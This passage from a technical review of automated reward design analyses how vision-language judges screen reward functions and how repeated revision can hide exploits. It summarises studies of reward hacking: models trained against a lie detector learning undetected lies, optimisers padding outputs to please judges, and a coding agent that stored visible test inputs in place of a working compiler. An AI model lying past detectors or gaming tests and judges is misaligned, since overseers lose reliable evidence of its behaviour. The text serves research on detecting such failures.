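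A VLM judge that mistakes an unfinished assembly for a finished one would make the same mistake when screening reward functions. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey from November, lists as open questions how reliably VLM judges distinguish states close to completion and whether policies exploit the judges' errors.

### Improving the evidence

Giving the VLM simulator data is the best supported of the available remedies. In Gran Turismo, it raised the VLM's agreement with people from 63% to 74%. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving the judge whatever it needs to assess success, such as velocity if the task is about speed. The paper's modified version of RDA, ERA-U, shows simulator states to the judge and scored higher than RDA on benchmarks. But ERA-U differs from RDA in five ways, so the states may not explain the higher scores. ERA-U also failed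 to produce consistently successful and natural behaviour on the care tasks and HumanoidBench.

The judge needs data relevant to the question it is answering. The VLMs that rated the trotting robot had information on whether it had fallen, but no record of its foot contacts, which define a trot. For the scratching arm, the judge needs the peak force and the duration of contact. The simulator should log these directly, and the designer should decide what to log before the search begins. RDA shows the judge the candidate's own reward components, so the code being evaluated determines which evidence the judge sees.

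Screening with a VLM also requires a rule for which source to follow when measurements and video descriptions conflict. ROOT instructs the language model that plans the next reward to favour measurements on survival and movement. For example, a policy whose episodes end after a few steps counts as a failure even if the video summary is favourable. Krafton AI's *Prompt2Policy* instead combines a code-based judge with a VLM that watches the video.

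More frames help a judge see brief events. Guaranteeing at least one image of anything that lasts ten steps takes about 100 frames from a 1,000-step rollout, five times as many as in the example above. This costs more, and Lee and colleagues mention context length, expense and weak perception of fine detail as limits on RDA's judge. A cheaper approach is to use the simulator's log to choose some of the frames, with a short burst around each contact, sudden acceleration or peak in force. The selection should still include a few bursts at random times, because the log only covers events that somebody thought to record.

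Several camera views can help a VLM, as they help human raters, and would probably have revealed some of the outcomes that were hidden in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. But they didn't prevent the questionable trot ratings.

Using a different model to judge policies than to write rewards is sensible, since a model may overlook the same problem in a policy that it overlooked in the reward. But a second model adds little if it receives the same evidence. If two judges each miss 20% of a kind of exploit, both miss only 4% when their mistakes are unrelated, but still 20% when the mistakes all come from images that don't show the exploit. Measuring how far the mistakes overlap requires an evaluator outside the search. Until that is done, a designer who can afford only one improvement should probably give the existing judge a force reading before paying for a second judge to look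 at the same 20 images.

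## What happens when screening and revision are repeated

The arithmetic for a single round applies to a search that drops rejected rewards. In most systems, however, a language model reads what the judge found wrong, rewrites the reward and submits the new version to the same judge. Revision can repair rewards that a plain screen would throw away, but it can also turn a visible exploit into a hidden one.

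### Repairs that cure and repairs that conceal

Suppose the scratching arm flails and a judge watching the video complains. The language model adds a penalty for fast joint movement. Under one version of the new reward, the policy learns to move calmly and press gently. Under another, it learns to hold still by bracing the tool hard against the patient's arm. Both look calm on video, so the judge passes both rewards, and both can become parents of the next batch. From then on, no comment mentions the hard pressing, so nobody asks the language model to fix it.

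The same problem arises wherever people correct only what they can see. A factory fined for visible smoke can fit a filter or run its furnaces at night, and the fines stop either way. Engineers rely on trial and error because failures show them what to fix next. A correction that hides a failure also removes the evidence that would have prompted a better one. But most corrective methods fix some faults and hide others, so the outcome depends on the balance between the two.

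Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about research written by AI systems in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. If training rewards the approval of human reviewers, they argue, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that iteration usually corrects such mistakes in fields where later experiments expose them. A simulator makes experiments easy and safe to run, which should help a reward search. But if every round relies on the same judge and video, later rounds are unlikely to expose what earlier ones missed.

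A simple calculation shows how much the balance matters. It starts with the earlier batch of 20 honest rewards, 60 visible exploits and 20 hidden ones. The language model rewrites each visible exploit until the judge passes it. A share p of these rewards become honest, and the rest become hidden exploits.

If p is 0.8, the rewrites add 48 honest rewards and 12 hidden exploits, so the batch ends with 68 honest rewards and 32 hidden exploits. If p is 0.2, it ends with 32 honest rewards and 68 hidden exploits. The table also includes the hard task from earlier, where only 1% of rewards were honest initially.

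| Share of rewrites that cure the fault (p) | Result from 20 honest, 60 visible, 20 hidden | Result from 1 honest, 94 visible, 5 hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68 honest, 32 hidden | 76 honest, 24 hidden |
| 50% | 50 honest, 50 hidden | 48 honest, 52 hidden |
| 20% | 32 honest, 68 hidden | 20 honest, 80 hidden |
| 10% | 26 honest, 74 hidden | 10 honest, 90 hidden |

In this model, a failed repair does no harm if the fault stays visible, because the language model tries again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of curing the fault, a 5% chance of hiding it and an 85% chance of leaving it visible, then p, the chance that the fault is eventually cured rather than hidden, is 10 ÷ (10 + 5), or two thirds.

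To see when rewriting makes things worse, call the starting numbers of honest rewards, visible exploits and hidden exploits H, V and D. After the round,

odds of hidden to honest = (D + (1 − p)V) ÷ (H + pV).

This is greater than the original D ÷ H when H(D + (1 − p)V) is greater than D(H + pV). Both sides contain HD, which cancels, and V then cancels too. What remains is

(1 − p) ÷ p > D ÷ H.

A round of rewriting therefore raises the ratio of hidden exploits to honest rewards exactly when that ratio is higher among the rewrites than in the batch. The number of visible exploits affects how much the ratio changes, but not whether it rises or falls. If the batch starts with equal numbers of honest rewards and hidden exploits, rewriting helps as long as it fixes more than half of the faults.

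On the hard task, the batch starts with five hidden exploits for every honest reward. Rejection alone could never raise the honest share above one in six, but rewriting can if more than one repair in six is genuine. If one in five is genuine, the honest share rises to 20%. A search may therefore have to repair bad rewards when good ones are rare.

With each repetition, the result depends more on p and less on the original batch. Suppose each later round keeps 40 of the 100 rewards at random, adds 60 new ones with visible exploits, and rewrites those 60. The share of rewards with hidden exploits then falls from 32% after the first round to 20% after the fifth if p is 0.8, and rises from 68% to 80% if p is 0.2. In both cases it settles at 1 − p.

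Rewards with hidden exploits become even more common if the judge prefers them. If they leave 10% more descendants per round than honest rewards do, their ratio to honest rewards grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, or 1.61 over five rounds. A population that started evenly split would end up 62% hidden exploits and 38% honest rewards. If hidden exploits look worse and leave 10% fewer descendants, the ratio falls by about 40% over five rounds.

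Eureka and RDA build each new batch from the previous round's winner alone, so any hidden exploit in that winner can pass to all of its descendants. In the earlier best-of-16 example, a hidden exploit won 19% of the time when it looked one standard deviation better than an honest policy. If each round carries that risk and an inherited exploit never disappears, the chance that the fifth winner has one is 1 − 0.81^5, or 65%. That estimate is too high, because a rewrite can also remove a hidden exploit by accident. A search that keeps several lineages, as REvolve does, is less vulnerable to a single bad choice.

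### Rejecting finished candidates and training against the judge

There is a good argument that rejecting finished candidates is much safer than optimising them against the same judge. Suppose 10% of candidate rewards are honest, and the judge passes 90% of honest rewards and rejects 90% of exploits. Suppose also that a small change to any rejected exploit would get it through.

Suppose two designers use the same judge and pass mark. The first discards each rejected reward and draws an unrelated one until something passes. The odds that a reward is honest rather than an exploit start at 10:90, and passing the judge multiplies them by 90:10, so a reward that passes has a 50% chance of being honest. The second designer keeps making small changes to each rejected reward until it passes. These changes get exploits past the judge without curing them, so the chance that the final reward is honest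 stays at about 10%. In the model above, p is zero for the second designer, who would need to cure about half of the rejected exploits to match the first.

Rejection works less well when the judge is weak and few rewards are honest. If 1% of rewards are honest and the judge passes them only twice as often as exploits, a reward that passes has a 2% chance of being honest. Passing three such judges with unrelated errors would raise the chance to only about 7%.

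The argument also assumes the draws are unrelated. In a reward search, the same language model writes every candidate from the same task description, so a run of failures suggests the task is hard. Suppose a task is equally likely to be easy, with half of all rewards honest, or hard, with 1% honest. If the judge passes 90% of honest rewards and rejects 90% of the others, a reward that passes at the first attempt has a 75% chance of being honest. If five candidates failed before it, the chance is only 25%. A designer who reports the reward that passed should therefore also report how many candidates the judge rejected.

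Reward search puts less pressure on the judge than training does. Selection can be measured in bits, and choosing one of n options provides at most log₂ n bits, so picking the best of 80 candidates provides at most 6.3. Gradient training can use a judge's verdicts thousands of times, each time adjusting the whole policy towards whatever scored well. But a few bits are enough to find a common exploit. If one candidate in twenty has the exploit, picking out such a candidate takes 4.3 bits.

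Information from selection also accumulates when each round builds on the last. Picking the best of 16 candidates provides up to 4 bits, so five rounds can provide up to 20, as much as picking the best of about a million unrelated candidates. This is an upper limit because descendants don't inherit everything that made their parent win. Still, repeated rounds can reach exploits that a single batch of 80 would almost never contain. Written feedback can add more information. In the package task, RDA's judge gives each of seven subtasks one of three scores, which can carry up to 11 bits per rollout, not counting any explanation.

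A search that sends the judge's comments back to the writer therefore lies somewhere between rejection and training. The new candidates depend on what the judge disliked, so the calculation behind the 50% no longer applies. But a language model can read a comment as a description of a fault and try to fix its cause, while gradient training follows anything that raises the score. RDA's repair of the package task shows both possibilities. The new reward rightly required the robot's palms to be on the box, but the code measured contact only by distance. The Gran Turismo runs without human feedback are also inconclusive. Most of them broke the limits on contact and track use, but the comments may never have identified those faults as problems.

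Feedback from the judge can be worth using even if the judge then no longer separates exploits from honest rewards. It changes both the odds before the screen and the ratio of pass rates in the odds rule. In the example, screening without feedback raises the honest share of candidates from 10% to 50%. Suppose that feedback raises the share to 60% before screening, but the remaining exploits now pass as often as honest rewards. The screen then adds nothing, but 60% is still better than 50%. If feedback raises the share to only 30%, the designer would have done better to use the judge only for screening.

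Rejection alone passes 18% of candidates in this example, so the designer has to train between five and six policies, on average, for each one that passes. That is practical for a simple simulated arm but much harder when each policy takes days to train. If feedback has made the search better at satisfying the judge, the designer also needs other evidence to tell whether the 60% is real.

### Selection needs something to select

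A search that selects for a judge's approval may produce no exploits, even if the judge has a serious weakness. Many different rewards would earn the same approval, and the search can only choose among those the language model writes, which may never include one that exploits the weakness.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) provides evidence for this from language models trained on maths problems, with another model's verdict as the only reward. To check their method, the researchers built a judge that accepted every answer lacking the usual box around the final result. The model began to exploit this at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. But in a run whose starting model had not been seeded with the behaviour, only 5 of 76,800 sampled answers lacked the box, and the model never learned the exploit.

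A designer can check whether candidates differ in ways that selection could amplify, without knowing how an exploit would develop. For example, if peak force differs between candidates and the judge tends to prefer those that press harder, selection can increase the force. If every candidate presses gently, selection alone can't increase the force, but a later rewrite could still introduce the problem.

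### When a lie detector leads to honesty or evasion

The clearest experiment on feeding a detector's results back into training concerns lying. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used 65,000 questions, each with background facts, one truthful answer and one that contradicted the facts. They trained a detector to recognise lies from a language model's internal activity. Simulated raters then scored truthful answers at 1 point, lies the detector caught at −1 and lies it missed at 2.

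The values seem to favour honesty unless the detector is poor. If the detector catches a share d of lies, a randomly chosen lie scores 2(1 − d) − d, or 2 − 3d, points on average. Telling the truth scores 1 point, which is higher whenever d is above one third. At a detection rate of 70%, a random lie scores −0.1 points on average.

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score best under a reward model that imitates the raters. DPO trains on pairs of answers written in advance, so the model has much less opportunity to try different answers. These are the results for three of the trained models.

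| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught during labelling | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying rose sharply once the detection rate fell below about 70 to 75%, to more than 85% of answers. Truthful answers still earned far more reward at that point than random lies would have, but the models had learned to tell the kind of lie that the detector missed. With DPO, lying increased gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

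A judge's detection rate describes only the exploits it was measured on, and a search that adapts to the judge changes which exploits appear. A judge that catches 70% of the exploits in an ordinary batch may therefore catch very few after a search has had many chances to find the 30% it misses.

The outcome also depended on a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a detection rate of about 70%, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. At the weakest setting, every answer followed the same template, which began with a note about responding with caution. The detector did not flag these answers, but a person reading a few of them would have noticed something was wrong.

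Some of the evasion was also shallow. One GRPO model's lies mostly scored below the detector's threshold, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but also raised more false alarms. Someone screening reward functions can similarly use the scores to see which candidates only just passed.

Cundy and Gleave recommend detection rates above 90%, training methods that explore less, a strong penalty for moving away from a trusted honest model, and a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling. Their numbers don't carry over directly to reward search, which tries dozens of rewards where GRPO tries thousands of answers. The study also used one dataset, simulated raters and fairly small models already trained to be honest. The general pattern is more likely to transfer. A search has more chances to find a reward that the judge wrongly accepts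 if the judge misses more, the writer tries more varied rewards, and nothing keeps the rewards close to one that people trust. But small revisions to a trusted reward also preserve any fault that nobody has found in it.

### Searches that learn what the judge likes

Evasion can arise without gradient training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes systems that repeatedly rewrite an AI agent's instructions and score the results. One judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords in the agent's explanations. The optimiser changed the instructions so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of those words. The score rose, although the passage added nothing of substance.

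The same work shows that revising a judge can also make it look better than it is. The researchers tuned one judge's prompt on 15 examples until it exactly matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, it matched them only 52% of the time. Anyone who adjusts a judge's instructions until it handles a few known clips correctly should measure its detection rate on different clips.

The best measurements of how the gap between apparent and real performance develops during a search come from software. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not tests that used the same features together. After every step, the researchers measured the difference between the two pass rates.

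The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and for some agents and search methods it grew in later steps. The worst gaps often grew too. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just stored the inputs of the visible tests. A search method that kept the best version found so far had a flatter typical gap than two methods that did not, but it never removed the gap.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is probably too broad. A sincere attempt with bugs in how its features interact would also pass the separate tests and fail the combined ones. In both cases, though, someone choosing a program by its visible score would overestimate how well it works.

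Patching each exploit as it appears may not end the search for new ones. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found that patching loopholes in simulated regulations redirected the search towards subtler ones.

### The evidence from reward search

No published study seems to count hidden exploits after each round of a reward search, so the model's most important number, p, is unknown for all the systems described here.

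The closest example is a search for rewards for training a small language model to solve school maths problems. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) ran five rounds of ten candidates and sent the writer a ranked list of scores after each round. The average score, which combines correct answers with proper formatting, rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the last.

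The best reward came from the fifth round. It gave 3 points for at least three lines of reasoning, whatever they contained, while three fixed rewards checked the format and the answer. The researchers suspected that a policy might pad its reasoning to collect these points. Correct answers averaged 6.5 lines and incorrect ones 5.5, and the correct ones contained more arithmetic, which is evidence against the simplest form of padding. But the researchers audited only the outcome of the finished search, so it is unclear whether exploits became more or less common over the rounds.

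*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines how people revise rewards by trial and error. Thirty people with experience in reinforcement learning wrote rewards for a small version of the grid world with food and water. They tried about four rewards each, also changed the learning algorithm and its settings, and submitted their best combination.

The researchers then tested each participant's rewards with three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of the algorithms. One participant's discarded reward kept the agent fed for about 138,000 steps in total, compared with about 1,000 for the submitted one. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, because the participants had fitted their rewards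 to one way of learning. The test is fairly easy to fail, since one better result with any of the algorithms is enough.

The submitted rewards often worked only in easy conditions. Of the 30 rewards, 25 had the right optimal policy when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. One reward made it optimal to stay at the water and drink forever. A judge who watched only the easier, adjacent layout could have passed 25 rewards, at least 11 of which would fail in the harder one. The study shows that experts can revise a reward, see it work and still submit one that rewards the wrong behaviour. It didn't compare first drafts with final versions, so it doesn't show that revision made the rewards worse.

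For automated searches, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests a related hope, that revision gradually brings a reward closer to the hand-written one. The researchers followed four search methods for five rounds and measured how far each round's best reward was from the reference reward. Their measure, called EPIC, first removes certain differences that don't affect which policy is best. It then calculates

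distance = √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2),

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards over a sample of steps. Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, and unrelated ones have a distance of about 0.7.

On ten robot-arm tasks, three of the methods produced rewards that were already close, at a distance of about 0.2 (a correlation of 0.92). Over further rounds, the average distance rose slightly for every method, by at most 0.06. Among the 40 combinations of method and task, the distance clearly fell in one and clearly rose in ten. On four other tasks, the distance rose by 0.06 for Eureka and 0.08 for RDA, stayed the same for the Gran Turismo method, and fell by 0.10 for a method called CARD.

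This doesn't show that the rewards became easier to exploit. A good reward need not resemble the reference, and some reference rewards are easy to exploit. Distance from the reference also had almost no overall relationship with the benchmark score. In these runs, the benchmark score was used to decide when to stop training, which influenced the rewards the search kept. The sampled steps also limit how well the measure can find exploits, because they came from policies that already did the task competently. If a reward gives a higher score for crushing pressure but none of those policies presses hard, the measure would hardly detect the problem.

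The researchers' explanation for the small gains in later rounds is more informative about p. Most of the rewards are weighted sums, and the researchers think later revisions mainly adjust the weights. Changing weights can fix a bad balance between terms, such as a speed term that outweighs posture, but it can't add a missing term. If the reward for the scratching arm has no term for excessive force, new weights may stop the flailing, but the reward still won't directly penalize pressing too hard.

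Another experiment in the same paper suggests that designers often don't need repeated feedback. The researchers had Eureka write 80 candidates for each of the ten robot-arm tasks and varied the number per round. A single round of 80 with no feedback did about as well as five rounds of 16; its success rate was 1 percentage point higher. On the three tasks that the search hadn't already mastered, the single round was ahead by 4 points, which is within the margin of error.

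Feedback was more useful with a small budget. With only 16 candidates, a single round did worst on three of the ten tasks, including inserting a peg and picking up an object. These results cover benchmark success on fairly simple tasks, not hidden exploits. But a designer with enough compute for 80 training runs could start with one large batch and withhold the judge's comments from the writer. If no acceptable candidate passes, the designer can then allow revisions, and should record which rewards came from revisions so that they can be checked more closely.

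## Checking the reward function itself

Designers can check a reward function more closely by examining it directly. A trained policy shows only some of the behaviour that its reward encourages, usually in a handful of rollouts, but a designer can compute the reward for any situation, including those no policy has reached yet.

The reward for the scratching arm has a flaw that can be found from its formula, without training a policy or filming a rollout. Its force term, x·e^(−x), is zero when the tool doesn't touch the patient and effectively zero at 3,000 newtons, where x is 1,000. If the tool's position and speed stay the same, the reward is therefore the same for crushing the patient's arm as for hovering just above it.

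These checks can't replace watching policies, because they don't show which behaviour training will produce. A learner may never find an exploit that the reward permits. And as the grid world with food and water showed, a reward that looks odd can train a better agent than one that copies the goal.

### Reading the code

Reading the reward function takes less effort than any other check. REvolve's best driving reward had a reversed speed term, and one of Eureka's revisions included a penalty that shrank as the object spun faster. Both formulas look plausible in code, but calculating each term at a few values from low to high would expose either mistake within minutes. Missing terms are harder to spot, so it helps to list what matters in the task before opening the code, and then look for each item.

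Comparing several candidates may not reveal a missing term either. In the Gran Turismo study, Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights in each generated reward to match one of the search's best rewards. The average correlation was then almost 1, so the rewards differed mainly in their weights. Refitting inflates the correlation somewhat, but a term missing from one reward is probably missing from many others in the batch.

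A second model can do the reading. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) tested this in algorithm search, where a language model writes programs that solve a problem directly instead of rewards that train a policy. The task was to fit 26 circles into a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii. Good solutions reach about 2.636. In the paper's system, Vesper, a second model reads each program after scoring and looks for tricks that exploit the scoring code. Programs it flags cannot become parents of later ones.

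The reader flagged 7.8% of the programs a strong model wrote in one setting and 16.6% in another, where the model could also consult a database of earlier attempts. The reader flagged none of the programs a weaker model wrote. Without the reader, the strong model's highest recorded score exceeded ten billion, which no arrangement of circles could reach.

A simple limit would have caught scores like that. When Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 from the runs without a reader, the best remaining solutions were at least as good as those from the runs with one. The paper doesn't report how many exploits the reader missed or how many legitimate programs it rejected.

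Reading reward functions also differs from reading the programs in Vesper, which contain the exploit itself, such as a trick that fools the scorer. A flawed reward function may contain only ordinary formulas, and the exploit appears later, in the behaviour of a policy trained on it.

### Eight sanity checks

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight checks that a designer can mostly do on paper.

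| Check | Sign of failure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane, without a good argument that this is safe | Flaw |
| Preference order | A trip that people agree is worse earns more | Flaw |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes per safe trip than people would | Flaw |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained policies repeat a bad behaviour that the reward encourages | Flaw |
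| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no effect on the reward | Warning |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | Warning |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward until the trained agents did well | Warning |
| Incomplete description | The designer has not written down the full problem, including when an episode ends | Warning |

Every reward from an automated search fails the trial-and-error check, because the search adjusts rewards until the policies do well. The other seven checks can still distinguish between candidates.

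Knox and colleagues applied the checks to published rewards for self-driving cars. For nine rewards, they compared a car that drives well for half its route and then crashes with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return. One of them gave a point for each metre of progress, so a car that crashed after 500 metres earned about 501 points and a parked car earned none.

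The other two rewards passed this test, but the risk-tolerance check showed how lightly they penalised a crash. One was for a car crossing a junction. The car lost 0.01 points for every step of 0.2 seconds, lost 10 points in a collision and gained 1 point for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a safe crossing takes 4 seconds and that a parked car waits for the full 20-second limit. The returns are then:

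- **Safe crossing:** 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- **Staying parked:** −100 × 0.01 = −1
- **Crash halfway across:** −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1

A safe crossing earns 1.8 points more than staying parked, and a crash earns 9.1 points less. A policy therefore breaks even with staying parked at about five safe crossings per crash (9.1 ÷ 1.8). A policy that crashed on every seventh crossing would earn more than one that stayed parked.

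To demand 100,000 safe crossings per crash, the designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 points to about 180,000. A penalty that large could teach an unskilled policy never to move, which is a common argument for keeping the penalty small. Knox and colleagues suggest starting training with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

The same calculation for the scratching arm has no break-even point. Apart from the small penalty for effort, the reward never falls below what the arm would earn by hovering over the patient without contact, so one good scratch outweighs any number of crushing presses.

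### Ranking recorded rollouts

After the first round of a search, the designer can test new reward functions on recorded rollouts before training more policies. CARD, one of the methods that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares, keeps rollouts from earlier rounds and calculates the total reward each one would have received under a new function. If the successful rollouts don't score higher than the failed ones, CARD doesn't train a policy on that function.

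Checking the reward function itself requires a record of which rollouts succeeded. In the paper's comparison, CARD used Meta-World's success signal, which switches on if the robot succeeds for even one step. A rollout in which the arm presses the button and then damages the panel would therefore count as a success. Where there was no success signal, the check passed every reward function.

While developing their own search method, the same researchers tried a simpler check. Before training, a verifier checked whether each candidate reward function gave a scripted expert a higher score than a random policy. It rejected none of about 600 candidates, and the researchers later removed it.

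That result is weak evidence that nearly all 600 rewards were good. An arm that moves at random rarely gets near success, so even a badly flawed reward will usually give an expert a higher score than a random arm. A useful check needs bad examples that are close to success, such as an arm that reaches the right place but presses too hard.

In *EvoNav*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026) relied more heavily on recorded behaviour when they searched for rewards that teach a robot to move through a crowd. They collected ten varied trajectories in each of 100 scenes and ranked them by simple rules that put success above progress and progress above collision. Each candidate reward produced its own ranking, and its score was the average correlation between that ranking and the rule-based one. Scoring a generation of candidates took only minutes on an ordinary processor.

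After ten generations of rewriting, this stage alone produced rewards whose policies reached the goal in 90.1% of runs. Policies trained on an expert's hand-written reward reached it in 89.4%, a difference within the margin of error. This is a good result for a test that takes so little compute and requires no policy training during the search.

Later stages did train policies, and they raised the success rate to 93.2% and cut collisions to 4.5%, from 7.9% with the hand-written reward. But the robot spent 7.7% of its time in places where people were about to walk, up from 4.2% with the hand-written reward. Rewards from Eureka and CARD led to almost as much intrusion. EvoNav's ranking rules covered only success, progress and collisions, so its first stage could not reject a reward for causing intrusions.

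### The trajectory alignment coefficient

The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how often a reward agrees with somebody's preferences. It requires pairs of rollouts, each with a label showing which of the two is better. The designer calculates the total reward for both rollouts in a pair and checks whether the better one earned more. (The Gran Turismo system uses the average reward per step, because its recordings differ in length.) If there are no ties,

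coefficient = (agreements − disagreements) ÷ number of pairs.

The result runs from −1 to 1, and a reward that ordered the pairs by coin toss would average 0. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, use a fuller version that allows for ties:

coefficient = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of agreements and Q is the number of disagreements. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number of pairs tied only in the labels.

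Suppose a designer has ten labelled pairs for the scratching arm. Eight compare a gentle arm with one that flails, and two compare a gentle arm with one that presses too hard but holds the tool more steadily. The labeller has force readings and prefers the gentle arm every time. A reward function that ignores excess force gives a lower reward to the flailing arms than to the gentle ones, but a slightly higher reward to the hard-pressing arms because they are steadier. It agrees with eight labels and disagrees with two, so its coefficient is (8 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.6. If it gave the same reward to both arms in each of the last two pairs, the fuller formula would give 8 ÷ √(10 × 8), or 0.89.

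Now suppose the labeller has only video and prefers the steadier arms. The flawed reward then agrees with all ten labels and scores 1, while a reward that correctly penalises force scores 0.6. A filter that kept the higher-scoring reward would discard the correct one before anyone trained a policy on it. A check built from past rollouts therefore misses whatever the labeller missed, whether the labeller was a person, a VLM or a success signal.

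More labels from the same source wouldn't solve this. Muslimani and colleagues studied rewards that a program fits to the labels by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient. They proved that, under idealised conditions, labelling mistakes don't change which reward fits best as long as every pair is more likely to be labelled right than wrong. A tired labeller who occasionally slips meets this condition, but one who can't see force and prefers steadiness doesn't, because they get nearly every pair of that kind wrong.

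Ten pairs are also too few for a reliable score. A reward that ordered each pair at random would have a 5.5% chance of scoring 0.6 or more. With ten such rewards, there is a 43% chance that at least one would do so.

This was a problem in Gran Turismo, where the search generated ten rewards per round and used the coefficient to choose five for training. The VLM's preferences supplied ten labels per round, so the filter had none to use in the first round and only 30 by the fourth and last. Ma and colleagues later pooled 400 labels from all their runs and tested how well the coefficient predicted which of two rewards would produce the driver that the VLM preferred. Its predictions were clearly better than chance only with about 100 labels or more.

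Even that figure may be optimistic, since the researchers tested the coefficient on 400 labels that included the ones that went into it. The test also measured success by the VLM's choices, so it doesn't show whether the filter finds drivers that are actually better.

Some evidence suggests that the coefficient helps people adjust rewards by hand. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone could see how much reward their weights gave each labelled rollout, and six people also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The labels also favoured landing on the pad, which is what the test measured, so the study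 doesn't show whether the coefficient helps with faults that a labeller overlooks.

### Searching for bad behaviour that pays well

A stricter test is to search for bad behaviour that earns a high reward. The least demanding way to do this is to edit a recorded rollout. Knox and colleagues suggest taking one with a fault, changing it as little as possible to remove the fault, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the faulty version earns more, the reward function probably has a loophole.

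A designer can also edit a fault into the recording of a good rollout. A single step of crushing force reduces the scratching arm's total reward so little that the arm could make up the loss if the force steadied the tool for even a few steps afterwards. Edited recordings sometimes contain physically impossible motions, so the designer should reproduce any suspicious case in the simulator.

Another option is to write a bad policy by hand and see how much reward it earns. The humanoids that hopped backwards or rocked in place came from this kind of test in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. The learned policies had already earned a high reward by flailing, but that might have been a quirk of training. The handwritten policies showed that the reference reward itself was at fault.

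Training can also do the searching. The designer chooses a measure of harm, such as force above a safe limit, and trains new policies on

candidate reward + λ × harm,

where λ sets how much the harm counts. As λ increases, the policies should cause more harm and eventually earn less of the candidate reward. The designer then looks at the most harmful policy that still earns, say, 95% of what an honest policy earns. If that policy injures the patient, the candidate reward does little to discourage injury, and ordinary training could drift into similar behaviour.

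Finding such a policy is strong evidence against a reward, but a failed search is only weak evidence in its favour, because the search may have been too short or the network too small. In the traffic experiment, for example, the small networks never learned to stop on the ramp. The search also targets only harms that the designer can measure. To look for unexpected harms, the designer could replace the harm term with a measure of difference from a trusted policy, then inspect the policies that differ most while still earning a high reward. Each search needs several training runs, so it is most practical for the few rewards that have passed every other check.

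### Treating a reward as evidence about intent

No search can cover every situation a robot will meet. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations where the designer tested it, not as a complete definition of the goal.

In their example, a designer tests a robot on maps with grass and dirt. The reward favours quick routes and dirt paths, and has no penalty for lava because there is no lava on the test maps. On a new map with lava, a robot that maximises this reward may drive straight through it. But a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the test maps, so the tests give no reason to think that the designer considers lava harmless.

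The formal model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in testing, though not perfectly:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V).

V is the average true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the test environment, and β reflects how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward. Calculating this exactly would require working out the behaviour that every possible written reward produces, so the researchers use approximations. The robot then plans to avoid routes that could be very bad under a plausible true reward.

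Suppose each step costs 1 point, a short route takes four steps and crosses two squares of lava, and a long route takes eight steps and crosses none. Under the written reward, the short route is worth −4 and the long one −8, so the robot takes the short route. If the true penalty for each square of lava is equally likely to be 0 or 10 points, the short route is worth −14 on average and −24 at worst, so the long route, still worth −8, is better on both measures.

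Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simple grid worlds, where the cautious agent avoided lava even when the designer hadn't given it a way to label lava. But the same caution might make the agent take a long detour around a harmless puddle.

A designer can use the basic idea without the full calculation. When a reward passes a screen, the designer records the range of speeds, forces and layouts in the rollouts that the judge accepted. A robot that later moves outside those ranges can slow down, stop or ask for help. This might have helped REvolve's driving policies in heavier traffic.

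It wouldn't help with an exploit that had already passed the screen. If the judge accepted a policy that pressed too hard, high forces would fall within the recorded range and wouldn't make the robot stop. The full calculation has the same weakness. It assumes that the designer chose the reward because it produced good behaviour in testing, so it would count the hard pressing as evidence of what the designer wanted.

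## Measuring how many exploits the screen misses

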